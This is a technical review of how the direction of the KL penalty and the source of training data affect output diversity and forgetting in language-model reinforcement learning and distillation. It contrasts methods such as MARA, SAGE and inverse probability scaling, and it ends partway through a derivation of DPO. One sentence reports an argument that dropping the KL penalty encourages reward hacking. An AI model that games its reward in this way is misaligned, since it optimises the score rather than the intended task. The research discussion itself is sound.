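*Beyond Mode Collapse* presents DMPO as an approximation to forward KL, but this description is doubtful. DMPO uses a squared difference, which stays the same when p and q are swapped and so does not distinguish forward from reverse. The paper uses it because the gradient of forward KL can explode when the policy gives a response very low probability, and justifies it as an approximation to KL when the two distributions are close, but forward and reverse KL are also nearly equal in that case.

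Averaging over tokens causes a bigger problem. Suppose two responses of 400 tokens have rewards of 0.5 and 0.4. The target makes the first 4.5 times as likely as the second, which requires their average log-probabilities to differ by 1.5 nats per token, or 600 nats over the whole response. A policy that matched the target exactly would therefore generate the first response e⁶⁰⁰ times as often and almost never produce the second, though it is only slightly worse. Training never gets that far, but it pushes the policy to concentrate on fewer responses. This may be why the entropy of DMPO's policy stayed below that of GRPO's during training, though the paper attributes the low entropy to confident reasoning. DMPO probably works, but for some reason other than covering the target as forward KL would.

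A method for image generators has a similar mismatch. In *TMPO*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also compare the policy's shares within a group with target shares based on reward, and they report 9.1% higher image diversity than earlier methods. In a toy problem with several rewarded clusters, GRPO collapsed to one cluster even with a KL penalty, while TMPO covered them all. They show that the log ratios log(p_i/q_i), weighted by the target shares p_i, sum to a forward KL. But the training loss weights the sampled images equally and uses their log ratios as rewards. Since the images come from the policy, these are the pseudo-rewards for reverse KL, apart from terms shared by the whole group. If that reading is right, TMPO preserves variety with a reverse-KL gradient, because its target includes several clusters and the log ratio rewards those the policy samples too rarely.

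### Keeping the direction and changing the reference

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, agree that the usual reverse KL penalty suppresses rare solutions, but they would keep it because it stabilizes training. They argue that removing it encourages reward hacking, and that forward KL improves pass@1 very little because it puts probability on text unrelated to the reward. The Lean results are consistent with their argument about forward KL, which raised pass@1 by 6.5 points, while GRPO without a penalty raised it by 14.7.

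SAGE keeps KL in the reverse direction but multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a guide function g(y), so the best policy is proportional to

g(y) ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

With an ordinary penalty, proofs A and B keep their nine-to-one ratio, however large the reward for a correct answer is. A guide function that weighted B over A by nine to one would make them equally likely. Because nobody knows in advance which rare answers are correct, Lee and colleagues use signals from the model itself, such as the entropy of its next-token predictions, which tends to be high where a solution could branch. Adding such guides to three reinforcement learning algorithms improved both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME, AMC and MATH-500.

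## The view that the target distribution decides diversity, whatever the direction

SAGE keeps the reverse KL penalty but changes the target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target distribution causes diversity collapse. They found that under common settings, a policy that optimized its training objective perfectly would give nearly all its probability to one kind of answer. On this view, a model that loses diversity has optimized its objective correctly, and switching the direction of the KL penalty will not restore that diversity.

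Korbak and colleagues distinguished choosing a target distribution from approximating it. GX-Chen and colleagues build on this distinction and attribute the loss of diversity to the choice of target.

### Either direction can fit two peaks

GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the standard two-peak experiment with two kinds of model. A single bell curve behaved as the textbooks describe. A categorical distribution, which has a separately adjustable probability for every outcome, matched both peaks under either KL direction within a few hundred training steps.

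A language model's distribution over the next token is also categorical, so they consider the second case the better guide. A real network is more constrained, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt and cannot adjust each probability separately. The experiment shows that reverse KL can preserve every peak, but not how often it does so in a large network.

### The best policy under each penalty

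With a reverse-KL penalty, the best policy is the tilted target, proportional to ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). With a forward-KL penalty it is β ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), which follows from a short argument. Suppose the policy shifts a little probability onto a response y. Per unit of probability, the expected reward rises by r(y), and the penalty falls by β ref(y)/π(y). At the best policy no shift between responses can help, so the total must be the same number, Λ, for every response:

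r(y) + β ref(y) / π(y) = Λ

Solving for π(y) gives the formula.

The same reasoning explains why training with this penalty does not follow a forward-KL gradient. If the objective were a forward KL to some target h, the gain from adding probability to y would be h(y)/π(y). For the two gains to agree up to a constant c, h would have to be

h(y) = β ref(y) + (r(y) + c) π(y)

The policy appears on the right-hand side, so this "target" changes whenever the policy does. With rewards of 0 and 1 and c = 0, each step resembles fine-tuning on a mixture of the reference model's responses and the policy's own correct ones. Training on the reference model's responses preserves that model's abilities, while training on the policy's correct responses reinforces the correct answers it already gives often.

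An example with two correct answers shows how each penalty affects variety. The reference model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 2%, and wrong answers 68%. Correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.1. Under the reverse penalty, the weights are 0.30 × e¹⁰, 0.02 × e¹⁰ and 0.68, or about 6,608, 441 and 0.68. Under the forward penalty, Λ must satisfy 0.032/(Λ − 1) + 0.068/Λ = 1, so Λ is about 1.034.

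| Distribution | A | B | Wrong answers | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 2% | 68% | 15 to 1 |
| Best policy, reverse penalty | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0.01% | 15 to 1 |
| Best policy, forward penalty | 87.6% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 15 to 1 |

The forward penalty leaves far more wrong answers than the reverse penalty and helps B no more. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why by splitting either penalty into three parts, which depend on the total share of correct answers, the mix among the correct ones, and the mix among the wrong ones. A right-or-wrong reward depends only on the total share. Changing either mix therefore adds to the penalty without raising the reward, so the best policy keeps both mixes as they were in the reference model.

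This weakens the case for using a forward penalty to preserve variety, but it describes only where training would end. During training, reverse KL resists the loss of a rare answer much more weakly than forward KL does, which is why Kruszewski and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion.

### How rewards and β set the odds

For the reverse penalty, the normalizing constant cancels when one response's probability is divided by another's. Writing G for the tilted target,

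log( G(y₁) / G(y₂) ) = log( ref(y₁) / ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

Suppose the reference model gives two responses the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the target distribution makes the higher-scoring response e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. A learned reward model can easily score two equally good essays 0.1 apart, and the target would then almost never produce the lower-scoring one.

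*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the best policy gives a nonzero probability to every action that the reference allows. That is true, but an action with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will almost never appear in samples.

Here the direction makes a large difference. If the same two responses share all the probability, the forward penalty gives odds of about 200 to 1, and the weaker response would have a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 256 samples. GX-Chen and colleagues wrote that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference rather than on the type of KL. That is right for equal rewards but too strong for graded ones. The published version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), is more careful. Its abstract lists the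 type of penalty among the things that define the target, though the paper still claims that both directions tend to concentrate on a single high-reward region.

When two responses earn equal rewards, the last term of the formula is zero and β drops out, so weakening the penalty never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) had already proved a special case, in which several answers are equally good and one is bad.

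When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which response the target prefers. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' toy problems, a common peak has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and a rarer peak has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely when

β = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.13

At β = 0.15 the common peak is slightly more probable than the better one, but at β = 0.1 the better peak is nearly twice as probable as the common one. At β = 0.01 it is about 10 billion times as probable. An engineer who wants both peaks has to find the right β for this pair, and another pair would need a different β.

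An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being spread out, changes the target in another way. With weight η on the bonus, the best policy is proportional to

ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) × exp( r(y)/(β+η) )

The exponent flattens the reference distribution. With η = β = 0.1, the odds of A over B fall from 15:1 to about 4:1. But the distribution over wrong answers also becomes flatter, and there are a great many of them. If the 68% is split evenly among 10,000 wrong answers, the best policy is wrong 45% of the time.

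There is some evidence from real models that the reward affects diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and the model rewarded for code kept 88%. The training problems presumably also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

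### Paying more for rare answers

If the odds depend on rewards and reference probabilities in a known way, one can choose rewards that make the odds even. GX-Chen and colleagues call their method for this Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold for a good response and picks an anchor z, the good response in the batch that the reference model finds most likely. Responses below the threshold keep their rewards. Every other good response y gets

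r(z) + β ( log ref(z) − log ref(y) )

The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference for the anchor. In the example, A is the anchor and B's reward rises from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × log 15, or 1.27. The tilted target then gives A and B 50% each and wrong answers 0.005%. MARA takes two lines of code and needs no outside measure of how different two responses are.

The bonus makes A and B equally likely only under a reverse penalty. Under a forward penalty, the same rewards would overshoot, giving B 84% and A 11%. GX-Chen and colleagues also describe a version that gives every good response the anchor's reward and reference probability. The two versions are equivalent under reverse KL, but the second would also make A and B equally likely under forward KL.

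For long texts, spreading probability evenly over good responses may be undesirable. A correct solution can be rare under the reference model because it uses an unusual idea or because it is oddly worded, and MARA raises the reward in both cases. Oddly worded solutions are far more numerous, so they would receive most of the probability under an even spread.

### MARA on random numbers, chat and molecules

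In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, had to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was formatted correctly. Across a range of β values and random seeds, the model settled on a single answer in all but one of the ordinary runs. In many runs with MARA, the model learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often while still learning the format, and MARA worked with either direction of KL.

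For a more open-ended task, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a learned reward model. They added MARA to the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO. To evaluate the results, they sampled ten responses to each prompt in a test set designed to measure novelty and scored them with a different reward model.

| Training | Training reward | Test reward | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct responses out of 10 |
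|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA raised the test reward and made the wording more varied. Variety of meaning, measured as the average distance between the responses' embeddings (numerical summaries of their content), stayed below the untrained model's level under every method. One would expect this if much of the bonus went to unusual phrasing, although the count of distinct responses is evidence against this explanation. The standard errors are about 0.25 for that count and 0.1 for the test reward, so most of the differences between neighboring rows could be chance. The forward version did at least as well as the reverse one on every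 measure except training reward, which hints that direction may still matter after the target has been corrected.

The last test was drug design, where a chemical language model writes molecules as strings of characters. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein with ease of synthesis, and each run could evaluate 10,000 molecules. In the main comparison, MARA increased the number of unique high-reward molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on a stricter one. Its advantage was less consistent when GX-Chen and colleagues varied the weight of the reward. In those tests, it found more molecules than the baseline in 9 of 12 comparisons. Broader measures of chemical variety hardly changed. These gains are much smaller than the one on random numbers.

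### Collapse beyond the target

The theory also doesn't fully explain the random-number test. Under the tilted target, 1 and 2 should keep their proportions from the base model, which produced 1 more often. Yet the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, and although most collapsed to 1, some must have collapsed to 2. A target that keeps the base model's proportions would not make 2 more likely than 1, so something in the training process must have caused the collapses to 2.

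For training without a penalty, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point to the same feedback that favored proof A over proof B in the Lean example. Training samples common answers more often and so reinforces them more. In a small simulation where all the correct answers started equally likely, GRPO amplified whichever one happened to come up more often at first, until it took over. An answer whose probability is much lower than 1 divided by the number of samples per prompt hardly ever comes up and can't recover. With eight samples, answer B at 2% has a 15% chance of appearing.

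Chance isn't necessary for this. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, remove the sampling noise and follow the exact average gradient for a policy with one adjustable score per outcome. The odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the policy's average reward. A and B earn the same reward, so a is the same for both, but A's larger probability makes its term 15 times as large. Treating the wrong answers as one outcome and following the equation from the reference model, the odds of A over B grow from 15 to 1 to about 200 to 1 by the time errors have fallen to 1%. B ends at about 0.5%, below the 2% at which it began, although it was correct every time.

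Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that maximizing expected reward makes collapse inevitable, whatever the algorithm. The equation depends on plain gradient steps on the scores, and natural-gradient methods, which rescale each step, would leave the odds of equally rewarded answers unchanged. A KL penalty also pushes answers back toward their reference proportions, and *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* shows that training reaches those proportions if it converges. But the push is very weak when β is small. With odds of 200 to 1 and β = 0.001, the penalty makes B worth only 0.0026 units of reward more than A.

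Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. Outcomes then no longer receive more total reinforcement for being common, and the policy settles on probabilities proportional to rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards, this spreads probability evenly over the correct outcomes. With graded rewards, it can be a poor target, because one excellent answer with a reward of 1 among 1,000 mediocre ones with rewards of 0.1 each would get a probability of about 1%.

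In practice, Sinha and colleagues estimate an outcome's probability from how often it appears among the responses GRPO samples for a prompt, and they set a minimum for the estimate. They tested this on Gemma-3 4B with puzzles that have a known, finite set of valid answers, such as all the causal graphs consistent with some observations. The table shows the share of valid answers each trained model found. Both methods used a KL penalty toward the original model.

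| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These improvements are much larger than MARA's on chat or molecules, but the puzzles suit the method because a program can check whether two responses give the same answer. Long proofs or essays in a group would normally all count as different outcomes, so the method would scale them equally and have no effect. The improvement also depends on group size. With groups of four, the method found only 17.6% of the valid answers on causal graphs, hardly more than GRPO.

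Lochab and colleagues also aim for an even spread, but they penalize unevenness only among correct responses, which avoids encouraging wrong ones as an entropy bonus does. On models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the method improved pass@64 on AIME 2024 by up to 10 percentage points while first-attempt accuracy stayed competitive.

### How large a reward gap each penalty withstands

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, extend the argument from single answers to strategies, which are groups of responses that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. On math problems, these groups roughly match recognizable solution methods. Even when every correct answer earns a reward of 1, training may reinforce some strategies more than others, so each has its own effective reward. Under assumptions about step size and response length, the paper proves that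 GRPO and two similar algorithms concentrate on one strategy with high probability. It also proves that a fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty cannot rule this out, because the best policy becomes arbitrarily concentrated as the gap between the best and second-best effective rewards grows relative to β.

The theorem covers both directions of KL, but the gap that each can withstand differs greatly. Let s be the reference model's share for the best strategy, and ask when the best policy gives that strategy at least 1 − ε. Huang and colleagues' sufficient gaps, divided by β, are

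Reverse KL: log( (1 − s)(1 − ε) / (sε) )

Forward KL: (1 − s) / ε

Jensen–Shannon: log 2 / ε

The table takes s = 10% and ε = 1%, and adds the exact threshold when there are only two strategies.

| Penalty | Sufficient gap ÷ β | Exact gap ÷ β, two strategies | Exact gap at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.68 |
| Forward KL | 90 | 89.9 | 8.99 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 69 | 2.2 | 0.22 |

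The gap in effective reward sufficient to make a policy 99% concentrated is 13 times as large under forward KL as under reverse KL. At β = 0.1, if effective rewards lie between 0 and 1, no gap is large enough to concentrate the forward-penalized policy that much. At β = 0.001, a gap of 0.09 is enough, so choosing forward KL does little to prevent concentration. Jensen–Shannon is the weakest of the three penalties, even though its sufficient gap is large, because the divergence can never exceed log 2.

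In Huang and colleagues' training runs, accuracy on math competitions often rose and then fell abruptly, including in runs with a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. None of the language-model runs was labeled as using forward KL, so support for the forward KL prediction comes from the theorem and toy experiments.

Mesh Learning, a proposed remedy, uses another model to suggest four solution methods for each training problem, and penalizes the policy when some methods gain probability faster than others. The penalty is a forward KL from an even spread, but it applies to each method's growth since the start of training. It therefore preserves the reference model's proportions, whereas MARA would even them out. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% accuracy with Mesh Learning, while GRPO reached 43.3% both with and without a KL penalty. Adding the suggested methods to GRPO without the balancing penalty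 also gave 43.3%, which suggests that the gain came from the balancing penalty.

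## The view that the source of the training data matters most

Diversity collapse affects the task a model is training on, but training can also damage unrelated abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In most experiments, SFT has caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Under the popular account of the two KL directions, the opposite should happen, because SFT minimizes forward KL, which is mass-covering and should preserve old abilities, while reinforcement learning minimizes reverse KL, which is mode-seeking and should lose them.

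Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting mainly because the model trains on responses it has just generated itself (on-policy data).

### Forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning

The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (the IFEval benchmark), answering multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). The SFT examples were correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and reinforcement learning used the GRPO algorithm. They then measured the average loss of accuracy (negative if accuracy improved) on the other two tasks, on competition math and on two tests of safety behavior.

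| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

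SFT also made the model worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's chat responses with GPT-4's, Llama's win rate fell from 41.6% to 11.6% after SFT on MMLU, but only to 41.2% after GRPO.

### One peak or two

To explain this, Chen and colleagues returned to bell curves. Their target distribution has an old peak at −3, which represents prior knowledge and holds 75% of the probability, and a new peak at 3.5, which represents the new task and holds the rest. They trained each learner until its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured how much overlap it had lost with the old one.

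A learner with a single bell curve lost 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, so it forgot slightly less under forward KL, as the popular account predicts. A second learner had two bell curves, one near the old peak and a spare one between the old and new peaks. It lost 0.12 under forward KL because it moved probability mass off the old peak to cover the new one. Under reverse KL it lost almost nothing, because the spare curve moved to the new peak, though it began to forget when the new peak was farther away. Chen and colleagues think a language model is more like the second learner because it already has many modes.

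The two runs differed in learning rate and training data as well as in KL direction. The forward-KL run used a learning rate (the size of each update) 15 times as high, because it never reached the new peak at the lower rate. It also trained only on samples from the new peak, so its data included nothing from the old task.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that this omission alone is enough to cause forgetting. Suppose the peaks do not overlap, and the learner already matches the shape of both and only has to choose the weight w of the old one. If the target is the new data alone, forward KL is log(1/(1 − w)), which is smallest when w is zero, and reverse KL is infinite unless w is zero. If the target is the full distribution, both divergences are smallest when w is 75%.

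| Target | Best old weight, forward KL | Best old weight, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| New peak only | 0% | 0% |
| 75% old peak, 25% new peak | 75% | 75% |

In this model, whether the old peak survives depends on whether the target includes it, not on the direction of the KL divergence. SFT can include it by mixing in old examples, as DPH-RL's rehearsal does. If a share λ of the data is old, the best weight for the old peak is λ.

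The analogy is also loose because a language model's old and new tasks have different prompts. Training on MMLU with either SFT or GRPO includes no safety prompts, so neither objective directly protects the model's behavior on them.

### Removing parts of reinforcement learning

GRPO differs from SFT in its data, KL penalty and advantage estimate, which scales each response's gradient by how its reward compares with the other rewards in its group. Chen and colleagues tested these differences separately.

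Setting the penalty's weight β to zero left gains and losses about the same, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. This weakens the explanation based on bell curves, because reinforcement learning without the penalty no longer minimizes a reverse KL to the tilted target, yet the models still forgot little.

They then replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that has no such advantage estimate. Models trained with REINFORCE also forgot little in most cases, but they learned less. On Countdown, Llama gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE, compared with 60.4 with GRPO, so the good retention may partly reflect a smaller change to the model.

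The source of the data made a large difference only when the data was recent. SFT on correct responses sampled from the model before training still caused severe forgetting. A 1-billion-parameter Llama trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when trained on a 70-billion-parameter model's responses. When Chen and colleagues sampled new responses at the start of each epoch, two Qwen models matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task with little or no forgetting. These runs still used the SFT loss, so a model can learn by forward KL without forgetting much.

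### The closest solution to the new task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer a reason why on-policy data should help. A task usually has many solutions, and they argue that reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. SFT pulls the model toward whichever solution the examples contain, however distant.

In one toy task, a small network is given a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. Suppose the base network answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 equally often for an even digit, which is always correct. SFT on labels that call every even digit 0 might make it answer 0 99% of the time. KL(base || tuned) would then be 3.2 nats, with no gain in accuracy.

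The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and forgetting meant losing accuracy on those pictures. Across about 500 runs per method, KL(base || tuned) on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, and SFT and reinforcement learning runs fell on the same curve. The R² was 0.93 for the opposite direction, KL(tuned || base), and at most 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved. In language models, the R² for KL(base || tuned) was 0.71.

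Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out the labels that are always correct and as close as possible to the base model's own answers. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, and SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning caused roughly as much forgetting as that network had shown. This fits the view that the target distribution matters most. On-policy sampling would then be one convenient way to find a target close to the base model.

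They also compared four methods on science questions. Models trained with GRPO or with SFT on their own newly generated correct answers forgot little. Models trained with ordinary SFT or with SimPO, which compares correct and incorrect responses from fixed data, forgot more. Learning from mistakes therefore doesn't explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

A short derivation shows why fine-tuning on fresh correct answers resembles reinforcement learning so closely. If a correct answer earns R(y) = 1 and a wrong one 0, the gradient of the expected reward is

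Σ π(y) R(y) ∇ log π(y) = Z Σ q(y) ∇ log π(y)

where Z is the model's accuracy and q(y) = π(y) R(y) / Z is its current distribution over correct answers. The right-hand side is the direction that reduces the forward KL from q to the model, with q held fixed. Each step of unpenalized reinforcement learning is therefore also a step of SFT on the model's own correct answers, and the target q moves as the model changes. Calling one method "reverse KL" and the other "forward KL" hides how similar they are.

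Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to the correct policy closest to the base model, but under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. One condition is that the model fits q almost exactly each time before q changes. Ordinary gradient steps do not fit q that closely, and Sinha and colleagues' equation shows that they increase the odds of common correct answers over rare ones. Reinforcement learning may stay closer to the base model than SFT does without reaching the closest correct policy.

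The result of training on old samples also fits poorly with this theory. Correct responses sampled from the initial model come from exactly the distribution that is closest under the theory, yet training on them caused severe forgetting. This may be because Chen and colleagues drew only five responses per prompt and trained on them repeatedly, so the model fitted those particular responses instead of the distribution they came from.

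### Where the forgetting law fails

Chen and colleagues also dispute the link between KL and forgetting. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27). GRPO had smaller KL divergences and less forgetting than SFT. But when the 1-billion-parameter Llama was trained on MMLU, SFT on its own old responses gave a smaller KL than SFT on the larger model's responses (39 against 48) and more forgetting. The same model trained on Countdown with GRPO had a KL of 71 and showed no forgetting.

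Later tests gave mixed results. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL from the starting model grew, though less so in larger models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but each correlation was based on only six runs. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities than an SFT model did, despite a larger KL from the base model. However, the reinforcement learning run started from the SFT model, so the experiment did not compare the two methods as alternatives.

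*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests why the law is unreliable. It proves that the loss on an old task is bounded by the KL measured on that task's own data. Staying close to the old model on the new task's prompts protects old abilities only if the two tasks' data are similar enough.

### Varying the source and the direction separately

Switching from SFT to reinforcement learning usually changes both the KL direction and the source of the training data. Distillation allows a cleaner test of which matters more, because engineers can choose each separately.

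Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, used this to independently vary the source of the text, the direction of the KL at each token and the learning rate. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into a 1-billion-parameter student on medical, science and arithmetic questions, with three random seeds for each setting. They measured forgetting by averaging the student's scores on seven unrelated benchmarks.

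At the lower learning rate, this average changed by at most 1.3 points, regardless of which model wrote the text or which direction of KL was used. At a rate five times as high, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In a finer sweep of learning rates on Countdown, training on the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's own in nearly every comparison. With forward KL, using the low rate instead of the high one avoided the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy.

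This is the best evidence against the idea that on-policy data is enough to protect old abilities. But the students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, most of the responses were short, and each teacher came from the same model family as its student. Text from a closely related teacher may do less harm than text from an unrelated model.

### A lower learning rate

Joshi, Srebro and Malach tested the same explanation on Chen and colleagues' tasks in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026). They reran SFT with the original settings, then with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Each cell shows the change on the training task, followed by the average change on the other tasks.

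| Model and training task | SFT, original settings | SFT, lower learning rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

In the most dramatic case, Llama 8B on MMLU, the forgetting disappeared and SFT did as well as GRPO. In the other three cases, most of the forgetting disappeared, but GRPO still learned more, forgot less or both. The original SFT runs in this comparison had used 10 to 20 times GRPO's learning rate. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower rate, but only for SFT on the model's own initial responses. That reduced forgetting but didn't reach the same target accuracy.

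The learning rate probably doesn't fully explain why SFT forgets more than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two over a range of learning rates and batch sizes, including the settings that worked for Joshi and colleagues on MMLU, and SFT still forgot more at the same accuracy. But their SFT examples for math and science came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, whose writing may have been very different from that of the small Qwen model they were training.

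Other papers also provide evidence that such a mismatch matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Gemma model and a Qwen model on responses from another Qwen model. The Gemma student forgot much more broadly than the Qwen student. On one unfamiliar science benchmark, the Qwen student even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a possible mechanism. In a simplified classifier, fitting the style of the examples can disrupt earlier predictions even when every example is correct. A reward for correctness alone does not push the model to change its style. On this account, data is harmful when it is unlike what the model would write, and on-policy data is safe because it is the most familiar kind.

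### What the direction still controls

Experiments that vary KL direction and data source separately find that direction also matters, mostly for accuracy and variety. In Piskorz and colleagues' tests, students trained with forward KL reached 71–73% accuracy in every setting, while those trained with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and did best when trained on their own text. When the two were about equally accurate on a single attempt, the students trained with forward KL solved more problems within ten attempts.

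*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that reverse KL lowered the student's entropy and forward KL raised it, whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. The source of the text affected entropy only a third to a half as much, and training on the student's own text raised it. The low variety in the output of students trained with reverse KL on their own text therefore comes mainly from reverse KL. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reverse KL lowered entropy on math, while training on the student's own text had little effect on it. Reverse KL raised average accuracy by 2.5 points, and training on the student's own text raised it by 1.8 points.

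Direction can also affect whether a model learns something new. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model learned facts from recent news by imitating a teacher. Changing only the direction from forward to reverse KL cut its accuracy from 38% to 11%. This result is expected because reverse KL's gradient nearly vanishes for tokens that have very low probability under the student, and the words of an unknown fact often do.

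### What on-policy data still helps with

Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). In SDFT, the student writes its own response, and the teacher, a copy of the model that has seen a worked example, scores each token. The paper that introduced SDFT described its loss as reverse KL, but the team later clarified that the experiments used forward KL at each token. The comparison with SFT therefore keeps the KL direction fixed, although SDFT's teacher also supplies a full distribution over next tokens instead of a single correct one.

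With settings chosen for both learning and retention, SDFT and SFT did about equally well on science questions and tool use. On US bar exam questions, SDFT gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 elsewhere, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. When Joshi and colleagues limited the loss to 3 points, SDFT gained 18.5 and SFT gained 7.3. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but took about 1.9 times the resources to train.

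On-policy data also helped Piskorz and colleagues' student models generalize. After training on arithmetic puzzles with three numbers, students that had learned from their own text did 10–15% better on puzzles with four than those that had learned from the teacher's, with either forward or reverse KL. This advantage did not always last through further reinforcement learning on the harder puzzles, where some students trained on the teacher's text started near zero and finished highest.

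## Preference optimization: which direction a loss on fixed pairs follows

On-policy training takes a lot of compute because the model has to keep generating new text. Many teams instead train on a fixed dataset of response pairs, in which an annotator has marked the better response to each prompt. The best-known method for this is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its derivation starts from a reverse-KL penalty, but its loss is a maximum-likelihood fit to stored data, much like SFT. Researchers therefore disagree about whether DPO is mass-covering or mode-seeking.

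### From the penalty to the loss

With a reverse-KL penalty, the best policy is the tilted target p. Solving its formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( p(y) / ref(y) ) + β log Z

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers response w to response l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels. DPO then puts the policy π in place of p:

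m = β log( π(w) / ref(w) ) − β log( π(l) / ref(l) )

Loss = −log σ(m)

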